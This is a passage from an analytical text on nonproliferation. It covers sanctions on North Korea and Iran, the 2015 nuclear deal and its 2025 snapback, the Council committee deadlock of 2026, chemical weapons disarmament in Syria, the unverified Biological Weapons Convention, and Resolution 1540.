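People who think the sanctions failed for lack of enforcement can cite the events of 2018 and 2019. After exports fell sharply, Kim Jong Un met President Trump and offered to dismantle Yongbyon if the Council lifted most of the economic sanctions of 2016 and 2017, so he evidently wanted relief. But he did not offer to give up his existing bombs, and he had already declared his nuclear force complete, so he could pause testing with little loss.

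North Korea's isolation during the pandemic is evidence against the idea that stricter enforcement would have disarmed it. The country closed its borders in early 2020 to keep out Covid-19, and by 2021 its recorded trade was almost nine-tenths below its 2016 level, a larger fall than sanctions alone had caused. The government kept its weapons, and in 2022 it launched more ballistic missiles than in any earlier year. Hacking helped to pay for this, and a government may bear hardship it has chosen more easily than hardship imposed from outside. Still, the Security Council probably could not enforce a tighter blockade than this border closure.

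North Korea's leaders say they need the bomb to survive, and they point to Iraq and to Libya, whose ruler fell in 2011, eight years after giving up his weapons programme. This explains well why they will not disarm now, but it may have been possible to stop them earlier. In 1994 they accepted inspectors and a freeze on plutonium in return for oil, reactors and better relations with Washington. They cheated by pursuing uranium enrichment, but they had much less to give up then than now. The best chance of limiting the programme therefore came before the first nuclear test, and it depended more on what the United States would offer than on threats from the Security Council.

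## Iran, 2005 to 2026

North Korea had left the NPT and tested a bomb before the Security Council imposed any sanctions on it. Iran has stayed in the treaty and has no known bomb, so other governments have had more than twenty years to try inspections, sanctions, a negotiated settlement and, from 2025, air strikes.

### From the inspectors to the Council

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group announced that Iran was secretly building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Inspectors followed up and learned that Iran had hidden nuclear work from them for 18 years, including uranium imports and centrifuge technology bought through A. Q. Khan's network. Britain, France and Germany persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment while they negotiated. In August 2005 Iran restarted the plant that prepares uranium for enrichment. On 24 September the IAEA's Board voted 22 to 1, with 12 abstentions, to find Iran in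 non-compliance.

The Board delayed its report to the Security Council, hoping the threat of one would be enough to make Iran comply. In January 2006 Iran removed the agency's seals at Natanz, and on 4 February the Board voted 27 to 3 to report Iran to the Council. Iran answered that the NPT gave it a right to enrich uranium for power stations. But its only power reactor, still unfinished at Bushehr, was to run on Russian fuel, and American intelligence agencies later concluded that Iran had been working on a weapon until 2003.

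In July 2006 the Council adopted Resolution 1696, with only Qatar voting against. The resolution required Iran to suspend all enrichment and reprocessing within a month. This made enrichment unlawful for Iran, though it was lawful for other NPT members, because obligations under the Charter prevail over those in other treaties. Iran did not comply, and in December the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1737, which banned sales of sensitive nuclear and missile technology to Iran, froze the assets of listed people and companies, and set up a sanctions committee.

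In 2009 Western leaders revealed that Iran was building another enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow. Iran had told the IAEA about it a few days earlier, apparently because it knew it had been caught. It argued that it had to declare a plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The IAEA's newer rule, which Iran had accepted in 2003 and renounced in 2007, requires a state to declare a plant as soon as it decides to build one. Iran is still the only state with significant nuclear activities under full safeguards that does not apply this rule, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

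Resolution 1929, of June 2010, banned the sale of tanks, warships and combat aircraft to Iran, forbade it to work on ballistic missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and created a panel of experts. Brazil and Turkey, which had just negotiated a fuel swap with Iran, voted against it. Russia and China voted for every resolution in the series, but only after weakening the drafts, and none of the resolutions restricted Iran's oil exports. The United States and the European Union (EU) restricted them separately. In 2012 the EU stopped buying Iranian oil and the United States threatened foreign banks that handled payments for it, and exports fell by about half. Because of the UN resolutions, the United States and the EU could more easily defend these measures as support for a collective decision.

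Iran kept adding centrifuges, from a few hundred in 2006 to about 19,000 by 2013. That year it elected a president, Hassan Rouhani, who wanted the sanctions lifted. Also that year, the United States accepted in private talks that Iran would keep enriching some uranium.

### What the 2015 deal limited

Iran, the five permanent members, Germany and the EU concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) on 14 July 2015. Its main limits were these:

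| Subject | Before the deal | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | Up to 20 percent, until January 2014 | 3.67 percent | 15 years |
| Enriched uranium | About 10 tonnes | 300 kg, weighed as uranium gas | 15 years |
| Installed centrifuges | About 19,000 | 6,104, of which 5,060 could enrich uranium | 10 years |
| Fordow | Enrichment plant | No enrichment | 15 years |
| Plutonium | Reactor under construction at Arak | Redesigned reactor; no reprocessing | 15 years for reprocessing |
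| Monitoring | Ordinary safeguards | Additional Protocol, plus surveillance of centrifuge production and uranium ore | 20 years for centrifuge production, 25 for ore |

The 300 kilograms of gas would contain about 203 kilograms of uranium, including 7.4 kilograms of uranium-235, a tenth of a significant quantity of low-enriched uranium. American officials calculated that Iran would now need about a year, instead of two or three months, to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, which left others time to notice and respond.

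The negotiators also agreed on a way to prevent deadlock over inspections. If Iran refused access to a suspicious site, a commission of the eight participants could order it to let inspectors in, and five votes were enough. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU could therefore overrule Iran, Russia and China. The process could take up to 24 days. Critics thought this gave Iran enough time to clean up a small laboratory, though traces of uranium are hard to remove.

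Critics objected more strongly that the limits would expire while Iran kept its knowledge and some of its machines. This was true, although the NPT's ban on nuclear weapons had no end date. The deal also did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. The Council's earlier resolutions had demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether, but Iran had refused for nine years.

### How snapback turned the veto around

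On 20 July 2015 the Security Council unanimously endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231, which lifted the earlier sanctions. Western governments worried that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore the sanctions. The resolution therefore included a procedure known as snapback.

Under this procedure, any state in the deal could notify the Council that it believed another participant was seriously failing to keep its commitments. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If that resolution failed, the old sanctions returned automatically.

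In an ordinary sanctions vote, Russia could protect Iran with its veto. A snapback vote was on a proposal to continue Iran's sanctions relief, so Russia needed nine votes in favor and no veto from the United States, Britain or France. Any one of those three could restore the sanctions alone. Germany could also start the process, but it had no veto, so it needed one of those three to veto the proposal or at least seven Council members to withhold their support.

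Russia and China had therefore given up in advance the power to protect Iran. The Soviet Union had refused a similar request from Bernard Baruch in 1946. Snapback was easier to accept because it applied to one country, restored only penalties that Russia and China had already approved, and would expire on 18 October 2025.

### The deal comes apart

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping its main nuclear commitments. He restored American sanctions and applied them to foreign companies as well. Although their governments wanted them to stay, European companies left Iran because they risked losing access to American banks and customers.

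Iran waited a year and then began to exceed the limits. It passed the 300-kilogram cap on enriched uranium in July 2019 and resumed enrichment at Fordow that November. It began enriching uranium to 20 percent in January 2021 and to 60 percent in April. It also stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, and the IAEA lost access to the workshops that made centrifuges. Iran could fairly complain that the United States had broken the deal first. But uranium enriched to 60 percent has little plausible civilian use in Iran, and no other NPT member without nuclear weapons has accumulated any.

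In August 2020 the United States tried to use snapback, arguing that Resolution 2231 still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members, including Britain and France, replied that a state could not leave the deal and still use its procedures. The Council took no action.

An IAEA report of May 2025 concluded that three undeclared sites had belonged to a structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. It found no credible signs that such a programme was continuing, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*. On 12 June the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance for the first time in nearly two decades (Alvira 2026, *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*). The Board based its finding on Iran's failure since 2019 to explain the old material and sites, and did not accuse Iran of building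 a bomb.

Iran responded to the Board's vote the same day by declaring a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning. The United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June, and the fighting stopped two days later. Israel had evidently been preparing for months, so the vote can hardly have caused the attack, though it helped Israel justify it.

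Neither attacker had the Security Council's permission, and both claimed self-defence. That claim was weak if the danger was a bomb that Iran had not yet decided to build. The Council adopted no resolution on the attacks, although in 1981 it had unanimously condemned Israel for bombing a reactor in Iraq.

### The votes of September 2025

Britain, France and Germany notified the Security Council on 28 August 2025 that Iran was breaking the deal. They had offered to postpone snapback if Iran accounted for its highly enriched uranium, let inspectors do their work and resumed talks with the United States. On 9 September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspecting the bombed sites, but the three governments did not think this was enough.

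On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. Only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favour, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. Nine members voted against and two abstained. A week later Russia and China proposed extending the deal and Resolution 2231 for six months, and lost by the same margin. Both drafts got only four of the nine votes they needed, so they would have failed even without a veto.

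The deadline passed at midnight GMT on 27 September, and the UN Secretariat announced that the six old resolutions were back in force. They again banned Iranian enrichment, most major arms sales to Iran, and work on nuclear-capable missiles. On 20 November the IAEA's Board asked for regular reports on whether Iran was obeying them. The same day, Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated.

### Did the sanctions legally return?

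Russia and China say that snapback never happened. Russia gave its reasons in a Council debate on 10 March 2026, recorded in UN Transcripts' *Non-proliferation* (2026). It argued that Britain, France and Germany had lost the right to use the procedure by breaking the deal. Russia said they had failed to secure the economic benefits promised to Iran, and had kept sanctions that they were due to lift in October 2023. It also said they had skipped the deal's procedure for settling disputes, which should come before any complaint to the Council. On this argument, the notification and the vote that followed were void, and Resolution 2231 expired on schedule on 18 October 2025, which took the subject off the Council's agenda.

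The European governments reply that they followed Resolution 2231 exactly and started the dispute procedure in January 2020. Russia says the procedure never properly began.

The European case is stronger. Resolution 2231 requires only that a participant "believes" there has been a serious failure, and it encourages but does not require participants to use the dispute procedure first. Russia's general principle, that a party should not profit from an agreement it has broken, is reasonable, and the Europeans had relied on a similar idea against the United States in 2020. But the United States had left the deal and the Europeans had not, and by 2025 almost every participant could accuse another of breaking it. If any breach took away a state's right to complain, snapback would have been useless in exactly the circumstances it was written for.

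No court has ruled on the question, and each government acts on its own view. In March 2026, the United States told the Council that Russia had violated the restored embargo by supplying Iran with attack helicopters earlier that year.

### A committee without a chair

Snapback restored the sanctions without anyone's consent, but the committee that administers them, created by Resolution 1737, works by consensus and must also appoint its experts that way. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026) says that the committee held no meetings in the nine months to June 2026. The committee received 13 requests for exemptions from the asset freeze and objected to none. The requests show that at least some governments were treating the sanctions as law. China and Russia apparently blocked both an American proposal to update the sanctions list and the appointment of the eight experts whom the Secretariat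 had nominated.

In March and June Russia tried to stop the Council from discussing the committee. The agenda is a procedural matter, so Russia and China could not veto it, and they lost both votes by 11 to 2, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. They could still block the committee's report, which left the Council with only the members' opposing positions to discuss, as the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum* records.

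The dispute then spread to committees that had nothing to do with Iran. Council members agree on the chairs of all their committees as a single package. Russia and China rejected any package that included the Iran committee, while Western members insisted on including it. As a result, no committee had a chair, including the one for North Korea. The country holding the Council's presidency each month did the committees' most urgent work.

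Security Council Report's *A Second Year of Delays in the Allocation of Subsidiary Body Chairs* (2026) found that the delay in appointing chairs was the longest since the Council first recorded these appointments in 1979. Committees went without briefings from their experts, and a working group on children in war had a backlog of seven country reports. The United States contributed to the early delay by opposing Colombia as chair of the Haiti committee. In the spring, Colombia suggested appointing the Iran chair separately, and the Western permanent members gave way. Russia and China still objected because the plan required the Iran committee to meet.

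In August the ten elected members and the five due to join in 2027 protested publicly. In *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*, Massoud quotes Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, who thinks Russia, with China's implicit support, was retaliating for snapback. The failure of Colombia's plan fits this explanation.

The sanctions have no end date, but the panel of experts' mandate was due to expire on 26 September 2026. On 17 September, days after the IAEA's Board had again referred Iran to the Council, the United States proposed an extension. Eleven members voted for it, Pakistan and Somalia abstained, and Russia and China vetoed it. Russia had also used its veto to close the North Korea panel in 2024. The Iran panel had been without members since snapback because the Council could not agree on whom to appoint (Nichols, 2026, *Russia,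 China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*).

### The war of 2026 and the missing uranium

After the June 2025 attacks, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. Over the following months it let inspectors back into nearly all the undamaged plants, but not the bombed ones. In February 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, attended indirect talks between Iran and the United States in Geneva. Two days after the second round, on 28 February, the United States and Israel attacked again. They killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and bombed mainly military targets. Satellite images showed damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz and severe damage to a heavy-water plant. Iran fired missiles at Israel and the Gulf states and closed the Strait of Hormuz to shipping.

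A ceasefire began on 7 April, and in June Iran and the United States signed a memorandum meant to end the war. It required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States to waive sanctions without permanently lifting them, according to the Associated Press' *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). The two governments exchanged fire again within weeks of signing it, and they have not reached the final agreement that was supposed to settle the details. In October Iran's foreign minister said there was no need to meet the Americans at that stage. On 12 November President Trump said he did not need a deal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026).

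Meanwhile the IAEA cannot say where Iran's uranium is. Its last estimate, for the day the bombing began in June 2025, was 9,875 kilograms of enriched uranium in all, nearly fifty times what the 2015 deal had allowed. The most dangerous part was 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 percent, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms. At 25 kilograms of uranium-235 to a significant quantity, the verified stock comes to

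*432.9 kg × 0.60 ÷ 25 kg ≈ 10.4 significant quantities.*

The full estimate is 10.6. Grossi has likewise said the stock would be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to make them.

Enriching it further would take little work. Producing a kilogram of 93 percent uranium from 60 percent uranium, with waste at 20 percent, takes only about 2.8 separative work units (SWU), compared with about 202 from natural uranium. The 27 kilograms needed for one bomb would therefore require about 75 SWU. One of Iran's better centrifuge models is commonly estimated to produce about 5 SWU a year, so some 170 of them, which would fit in a small building, could do this in roughly a month.

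This is why the new enrichment plant at Isfahan worries the inspectors. In November 2026 the IAEA reported that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe it is in the tunnels near Isfahan where Iran stored much of its highly enriched uranium. The agency has seen regular vehicle traffic at the entrance. The plant may never have operated, and the bombing may have wrecked it, but nobody outside Iran can check.

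Since the war began, inspectors have visited only the power station at Bushehr. Liechtenstein (2026), in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, reports that Iran told the IAEA in November that it could not discuss further inspections while the American president was threatening to bomb its nuclear sites. Iran also complained that it had no guarantee that the United States, which sits on the IAEA's Board, would not use the results to choose targets. This fear is reasonable, since Iran has been attacked twice and American intelligence exploited the UN inspections in Iraq. But Iran still has a legal duty to account for its nuclear material, and the Western governments on the Board say that Grossi sees no technical obstacle to a visit.

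### What worked on Iran

The inspectors missed Natanz and Fordow until exiles or foreign intelligence services exposed them. Once they had access, they measured what was there very accurately. Until June 2025, they could state the size of Iran's stock of its most highly enriched uranium to within a few kilograms, and all of Iran's known enrichment was under safeguards. They could not make Iran stop enriching, and their reports were most useful when a government was using them to negotiate with Iran.

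UN sanctions made the programme more expensive but did not stop it growing. The American and European oil sanctions, along with Washington's decision to accept some enrichment, probably did more to get Iran to negotiate. The restored UN sanctions have so far had little measurable effect. The United States has kept its own sanctions in place since reimposing them in 2018, and Russia and China ignore the UN ones.

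The 2015 deal reduced Iran's enriched uranium by about 98 percent and removed two-thirds of its centrifuges, and inspectors could confirm both. No other measure had as large a verifiable effect. The deal's weakness was that an American president could end it alone. Snapback was designed to deal with Iranian cheating and gave Iran no remedy if the Americans left. The deal's defenders cannot prove that Iran would have kept to the limits for the full term, but it did keep to the main ones for a year after the American withdrawal.

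The case for the bombing is stronger than its critics usually acknowledge. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that the June 2025 attacks knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges (Iran International, *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says*, 2025). Iran is not known to have enriched any uranium since. It would probably need years to rebuild an industry of that size, but much less time to assemble the few centrifuges needed to finish enriching the uranium it already has. The attacks also ended the measurements that would show whether Iran was doing this, and gave its leaders a stronger reason to want a bomb. If both sides had kept the 2015 deal, its 300-kilogram limit on Iran's enriched uranium would have stayed in force until January 2031.

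## Chemical and biological weapons: how far the nuclear model was copied

When the IAEA lost track of Iran's uranium, it knew how many kilograms it was looking for. Inspectors could not give such a figure for a country's anthrax or nerve gas ingredients, because ordinary laboratories and factories handle the same materials. Governments still borrowed a good deal from nuclear control when they banned chemical and biological weapons, and they improved on it in one respect.

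### A ban that covers the great powers

The 1925 Geneva Protocol prohibited the use of poison gas in war but let governments keep stocks of it, and many reserved the right to retaliate in kind. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans possession as well. It has 193 members and, unlike the NPT, gives none of them the right to keep the weapons. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan have not joined.

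The United States and Russia had the two largest stocks of chemical weapons. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction* puts them at nearly 30,000 and roughly 40,000 tonnes. Both governments had to destroy their stocks in front of inspectors from the treaty's agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Both missed the 2007 deadline and the extended deadline of 2012. Russia finished in 2017, and the United States destroyed its last declared munition in Kentucky on 7 July 2023. By then, inspectors had verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes that members had declared, according to the OPCW (2023).

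The other members set new dates and kept the inspectors in place, although they could have treated the delays as violations. This was sensible, since neither government was trying to keep its weapons. Both had less need for chemical weapons because they had nuclear weapons and because gas is unreliable against soldiers with masks and protective suits. The great powers' willingness to give up chemical weapons is therefore weak evidence that they would give up something they valued more.

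### Inspecting an industry that cannot be counted

The convention treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner has it for a permitted purpose, in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. This definition covers poisons that nobody has invented yet, but inspectors need something more concrete to look for, so the convention also has three lists of chemicals. The strictest list includes sarin and mustard gas, which have almost no peaceful uses, and a state may hold no more than a tonne in total of the chemicals on it. The loosest includes phosgene, a gas that killed many soldiers in the First World War and that factories now use to make plastics.

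Ralf Trapp, a chemist, advised the treaty's negotiators and then worked at the OPCW for 13 years. In *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Trapp (2019) finds that the strict accounting used for uranium does not suit chemistry, except for declared weapons and the special equipment that made them. A plant that makes 100,000 tonnes of phosgene a year and measures it to within 1 percent has an uncertainty of 1,000 tonnes, not far short of the whole arsenal that Syria declared in 2013. OPCW inspectors therefore rely on spot checks, choosing plants partly by risk.

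OPCW inspectors make few of these checks. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) reports 200 industry inspections planned for 2025, against a target of 241 that the agency expects to meet in 2027. About 5,000 industrial sites are open to inspection, so even at the target rate inspectors would visit the average site about once every 20 years, though they visit the most sensitive plants more often. The agency is also short of money. Members paid so late in 2025 that it had spent its entire reserve by October.

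### The inspection nobody has asked for

The treaty has a stronger tool for investigating suspected cheating than anything in the NPT. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory, and the accused government has no right to refuse. No state has a veto in the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council, which can stop the inspection only if 31 members, a three-quarters majority, vote against it within 12 hours. The inspected state may cover equipment unrelated to the complaint and negotiate over which rooms the team enters, but it must provide access within 108 hours of the team's arrival in the country.

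No government has ever requested a challenge inspection. One reason is that the accuser takes most of the risk. It may have to reveal what its spies know. Four and a half days is long enough to move a small stock or scrub a laboratory, and if the team then finds nothing, the accused can claim to have been cleared. A rival can also retaliate by demanding to inspect one of the accuser's own military sites. Governments have usually preferred to raise their suspicions privately. A first request will look more hostile the longer the procedure goes unused.

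A gas attack killed about 43 people in the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) examines whether Syria should be the first country to undergo a challenge inspection. But other governments already had an easier way to request an inspection, because a special decision of 2013 let any member name a suspicious site for the OPCW to inspect. Inspectors lacked safe access and honest answers, and a challenge inspection would not have provided either.

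The OPCW's staff cannot open a case on their own. When chemical attacks were reported in Sudan's civil war, the agency monitored the reports but had to wait for its members to act. In 2025 Benin, Chad and Mauritania used a milder procedure to ask Sudan for an explanation. Ukraine has asked the OPCW for help three times, and each time two laboratories found CS in samples from the front. CS is a tear gas that police may use but armies may not. Ukraine had asked the OPCW only to identify the chemical, so the agency's reports did not cover who had used it.

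### Syria's declared arsenal

On 21 August 2013 rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus, killing an estimated 1,400 people. President Barack Obama, who had called the use of chemical weapons a "red line", prepared to bomb Syria but met resistance in Congress. Russia, Syria's ally, then proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons. The American and Russian foreign ministers agreed on a plan in mid-September, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention.

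The Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2118 on 27 September. It obliged Syria to let inspectors go anywhere and to carry out the OPCW's timetable, which called for destroying everything by the middle of 2014. The Council also decided to impose measures under Chapter VII if Syria did not comply or if anyone in the country used chemical weapons. But it would have to adopt those measures in a new resolution, which Russia could veto.

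Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Trucks took them through a war zone to the port of Latakia, and Danish and Norwegian ships carried them away. The United States neutralised the most dangerous part, some 600 tonnes, aboard a ship in the Mediterranean, and plants in Europe and the United States destroyed the rest. The last load left Syria on 23 June 2014, nine months after the resolution. No other country has given up so large an arsenal so quickly in the middle of a war. Syria's disarmament seems to have required both pressure from an ally and an American threat of force.

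### The investigators and the veto

The attacks continued, and from April 2014 helicopters dropped cylinders of chlorine on rebel towns. Chlorine is not on any of the treaty's lists because it is needed to purify water, so Syria did not have to declare it. Using it as a weapon still violated the treaty. The OPCW sent a fact-finding mission, but the organization's member states had instructed it to establish only whether someone had used a chemical weapon, not who.

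In August 2015 the Security Council unanimously created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, a UN and OPCW team, to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. It blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group for two mustard gas attacks. In February 2017 Britain, France and the United States proposed sanctions on Syrians and companies linked to the attacks. Russia and China vetoed them, so the Council did not keep the promise it had made in Resolution 2118.

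Sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun that April. The joint team concluded in October that the Syrian government was responsible, partly on chemical evidence. The sarin contained impurities that matched an ingredient from Syria's stockpile, which the OPCW had sampled when removing it in 2014. Russia objected that the investigators had never visited the town and had taken no samples at the airbase from which the attack supposedly came. These were gaps in the investigation, but the town was too dangerous to visit and the impurities were hard to explain otherwise. In less than a month, Russia vetoed three resolutions that would have extended the team's mandate, and the team closed in November 2017.

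The United States bombed Syria after the attack on Khan Shaykhun and again, with Britain and France, after the attack on Douma. The Security Council authorized neither bombing.

With the Council unable to act, the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 in June 2018 to give the agency its own team for identifying perpetrators. The team's first report, in April 2020, blamed the Syrian air force for attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. According to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*, this was the first time the agency's staff had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons. A year later the members suspended Syria's voting rights. Russia could not block any of this because no state has a veto at the OPCW, but the agency had no harsher penalty of its own. Reuters' *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*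 (2026) calls the suspension largely symbolic.

### What the new government found

OPCW inspectors had reported since 2014 that they could not confirm Syria's declaration. After rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, the new government invited the inspectors in, and they learned that Assad's officials had deliberately left out important parts of the programme. Syria had declared 26 sites, and the United Nations' *Over 100 Additional Sites May Be Linked to Syria’s Chemical-Weapons Programme* reports that more than 100 others may have been involved.

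In May 2026 an OPCW team found a large cache of undeclared weapons in Syria, including rockets of the type that hit Ghouta. Syria told the Security Council that it had arranged 32 visits and handed over 60,000 pages of documents, according to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. Russia's delegate replied that the OPCW had compromised itself long ago and that others should check the findings carefully. The agency's members restored Syria's vote in July. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such work in Syria since 2014, as Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports. On 23 November a Syrian minister announced the destruction of a first chemical missile, according to Shatta's *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (2026).

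There may never be a complete list of Syria's chemical weapons. After Assad fell, Israel bombed known chemical weapons sites to keep their contents from extremists, and probably destroyed evidence along with the weapons. The war with Iran forced the OPCW to evacuate its team in March 2026. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, said he did not expect a fully accurate declaration. Syria's government cannot pay for the work, and *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination* (Kimball, 2026) reports that seven partner states are funding it.

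The inspectors' doubts were therefore correct for ten years, but the inspectors could do little while the government that was hiding the weapons stayed in power. In Iraq they had faced the opposite problem, because the government could not prove it had destroyed weapons it no longer had. Inspectors can often tell that a declaration is wrong well before they can tell whether it omits hidden weapons or only lacks proof that old ones were destroyed.

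### Why nobody inspects for germ weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and possession of biological weapons but has no inspectors. An office of about four people in Geneva helps its members with meetings and paperwork. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty may complain to the Security Council, where the veto applies. Only Russia has done so, in 2022, when it accused the United States of running weapons laboratories in Ukraine. It offered little evidence, and only China joined it in voting for an investigation.

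Governments accepted a biological weapons treaty without inspection partly because they thought the weapons had little military value. The United States had ended its own programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the treaty but secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people. A leak of anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people in 1979. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Moscow did not admit to the programme until 1992.

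Nuclear accounting would not have exposed it. An inspector can add up the uranium entering and leaving a plant because uranium does not multiply. A bacterium that divides every half hour goes through 20 doublings in ten hours. If it has enough food, one milligram becomes

*1 mg × 2²⁰ ≈ 1.05 kg.*

Biological weapons have no equivalent of the "significant quantity" used in nuclear safeguards, because any living sample is enough to grow a new stock. A laboratory could give up all its declared stock, keep a speck in a freezer and replace everything the next day. Many of the organisms also exist in nature, and laboratories can now build some viruses without a sample, from a published genetic sequence.

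It is also hard to tell a weapons plant from a vaccine plant. Vaccine makers grow dangerous microbes in the same steel tanks that a weapons programme would use, and they can sterilise the tanks between batches. In 1999 and 2000 American defence researchers tested how hard it would be to notice a small germ plant. They built one in the Nevada desert from ordinary commercial equipment and produced a harmless relative of anthrax. Even finding anthrax in a plant proves little, because the treaty allows members to keep it for making vaccines. Whether the owner is breaking the treaty depends on the purpose and the quantity, and the owner can change both quickly.

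Inspectors can still learn something by counting other things. In Iraq, UNSCOM traced imports of nearly 40 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrients bacteria are grown in, which was far more than the country's hospitals could have used. The finding helped force Iraq's first admission in 1995. But UNSCOM could search anywhere and question anyone, and no government has offered inspectors such powers over its own laboratories.

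### The talks that collapsed and the talks that continue

From 1995, negotiators worked on a protocol that would have added inspection to the biological weapons treaty. Members would have declared their most relevant laboratories and plants and admitted inspectors for occasional visits, and a new organisation could have investigated suspicious sites and outbreaks. By 2001 the draft was about 210 pages long. That July the American delegate, Donald Mahley, rejected it and said no amendment could save it. The American government argued that the protocol would not catch a determined cheat, would expose drug companies' secrets and American defensive research, and could weaken export controls. Because the talks required consensus, the American rejection ended them. In December the United States proposed dissolving the negotiating group, and that year's review conference broke up without a result.

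The Americans were right that inspectors could not have certified a country as clean. But the draft's supporters wanted something more modest: to make a cheating country keep its account of its laboratories consistent for years, with some risk that a visiting inspector would notice a discrepancy. The United States offered no binding alternative. Its objection about defensive research may have mattered more than it admitted, since inspectors might well have asked about projects like the plant in Nevada. China, Iran and Russia also disliked parts of the draft, but because the United States rejected it, they never had to say whether they would have accepted it.

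A review conference in 2022 set up a working group to try again. Its draft report would create one body to advise on scientific developments, another to help poorer members with biology and medicine, and a third to discuss compliance and verification. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by the specialist Richard Guthrie, covers the August session in Geneva. Delegates spent part of the second day discussing whether "biannually" in an earlier agreement had meant twice a year or every two years. By then they had formally agreed on 90.6 percent of the text, but the chair had set aside the hardest subjects, including economic sanctions and the role of consensus.

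Iran and Russia had raised most of the objections in recent sessions. At the August session, the United States also questioned the phrase "legally-binding" in the passage on verification and objected to money from donors outside the treaty, such as the European Union. The session ended with only a procedural report and a new draft. The group's last meeting is due to open on 7 December 2026, and its results will go to a review conference in 2027.

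Even success would not bring inspection any closer for some time. CBW Events describes a sequence in which the new bodies would report to the following review conference in 2032, when the convention will be 60 years old, and real negotiations might begin after that.

Guthrie thinks the treaty deserves much of the credit for keeping biological weapons rare. It has certainly made them disreputable enough that even the Soviet Union hid its programme. But germs are also slow, unpredictable and liable to infect the attacker's own side, so most armies may never have wanted them. As with the NPT, it is hard to separate the treaty's effect from its members' lack of interest in breaking it.

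### Resolution 1540 and the Council as lawmaker

The treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons mainly restrain governments. In 1995 a Japanese cult, Aum Shinrikyo, made its own sarin and released it in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people. In early 2004 A. Q. Khan confessed to selling centrifuge technology, and investigators found that some members of his network might not have broken any law where they worked.

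The Security Council responded by unanimously adopting Resolution 1540 on 28 April 2004. The resolution ordered every state to ban private groups and individuals from making, acquiring, possessing, transporting or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also required states to keep track of dangerous materials, guard them, and control their borders and exports.

Because the Council acted under Chapter VII and wrote "decides" before the main obligations, the rules bound every UN member at once, without anyone having to sign a treaty. India and Israel, which had refused to sign the NPT and had no seat on the Council, now had to pass laws against nuclear trafficking.

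Many governments objected that the Council was legislating. Its earlier orders had mostly dealt with particular countries and crises, while this one laid down general rules with no end date. The main precedent was a resolution on the financing of terrorism, passed soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The objectors could also point to Article 26 of the Charter, under which the Council only proposes arms regulations, and to the fact that the new rules did not restrict the five permanent members' own arsenals.

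Its sponsors replied that the danger was urgent and that traffickers would move to whichever countries stayed outside a new treaty. They held an open debate in which dozens of other states spoke, and revised the draft. The final text says that it does not change anyone's rights or duties under the existing treaties, and lets each state choose its own laws. The General Assembly's record gave the sponsors some support, since its 2005 treaty against nuclear terrorism took about seven years of talks.

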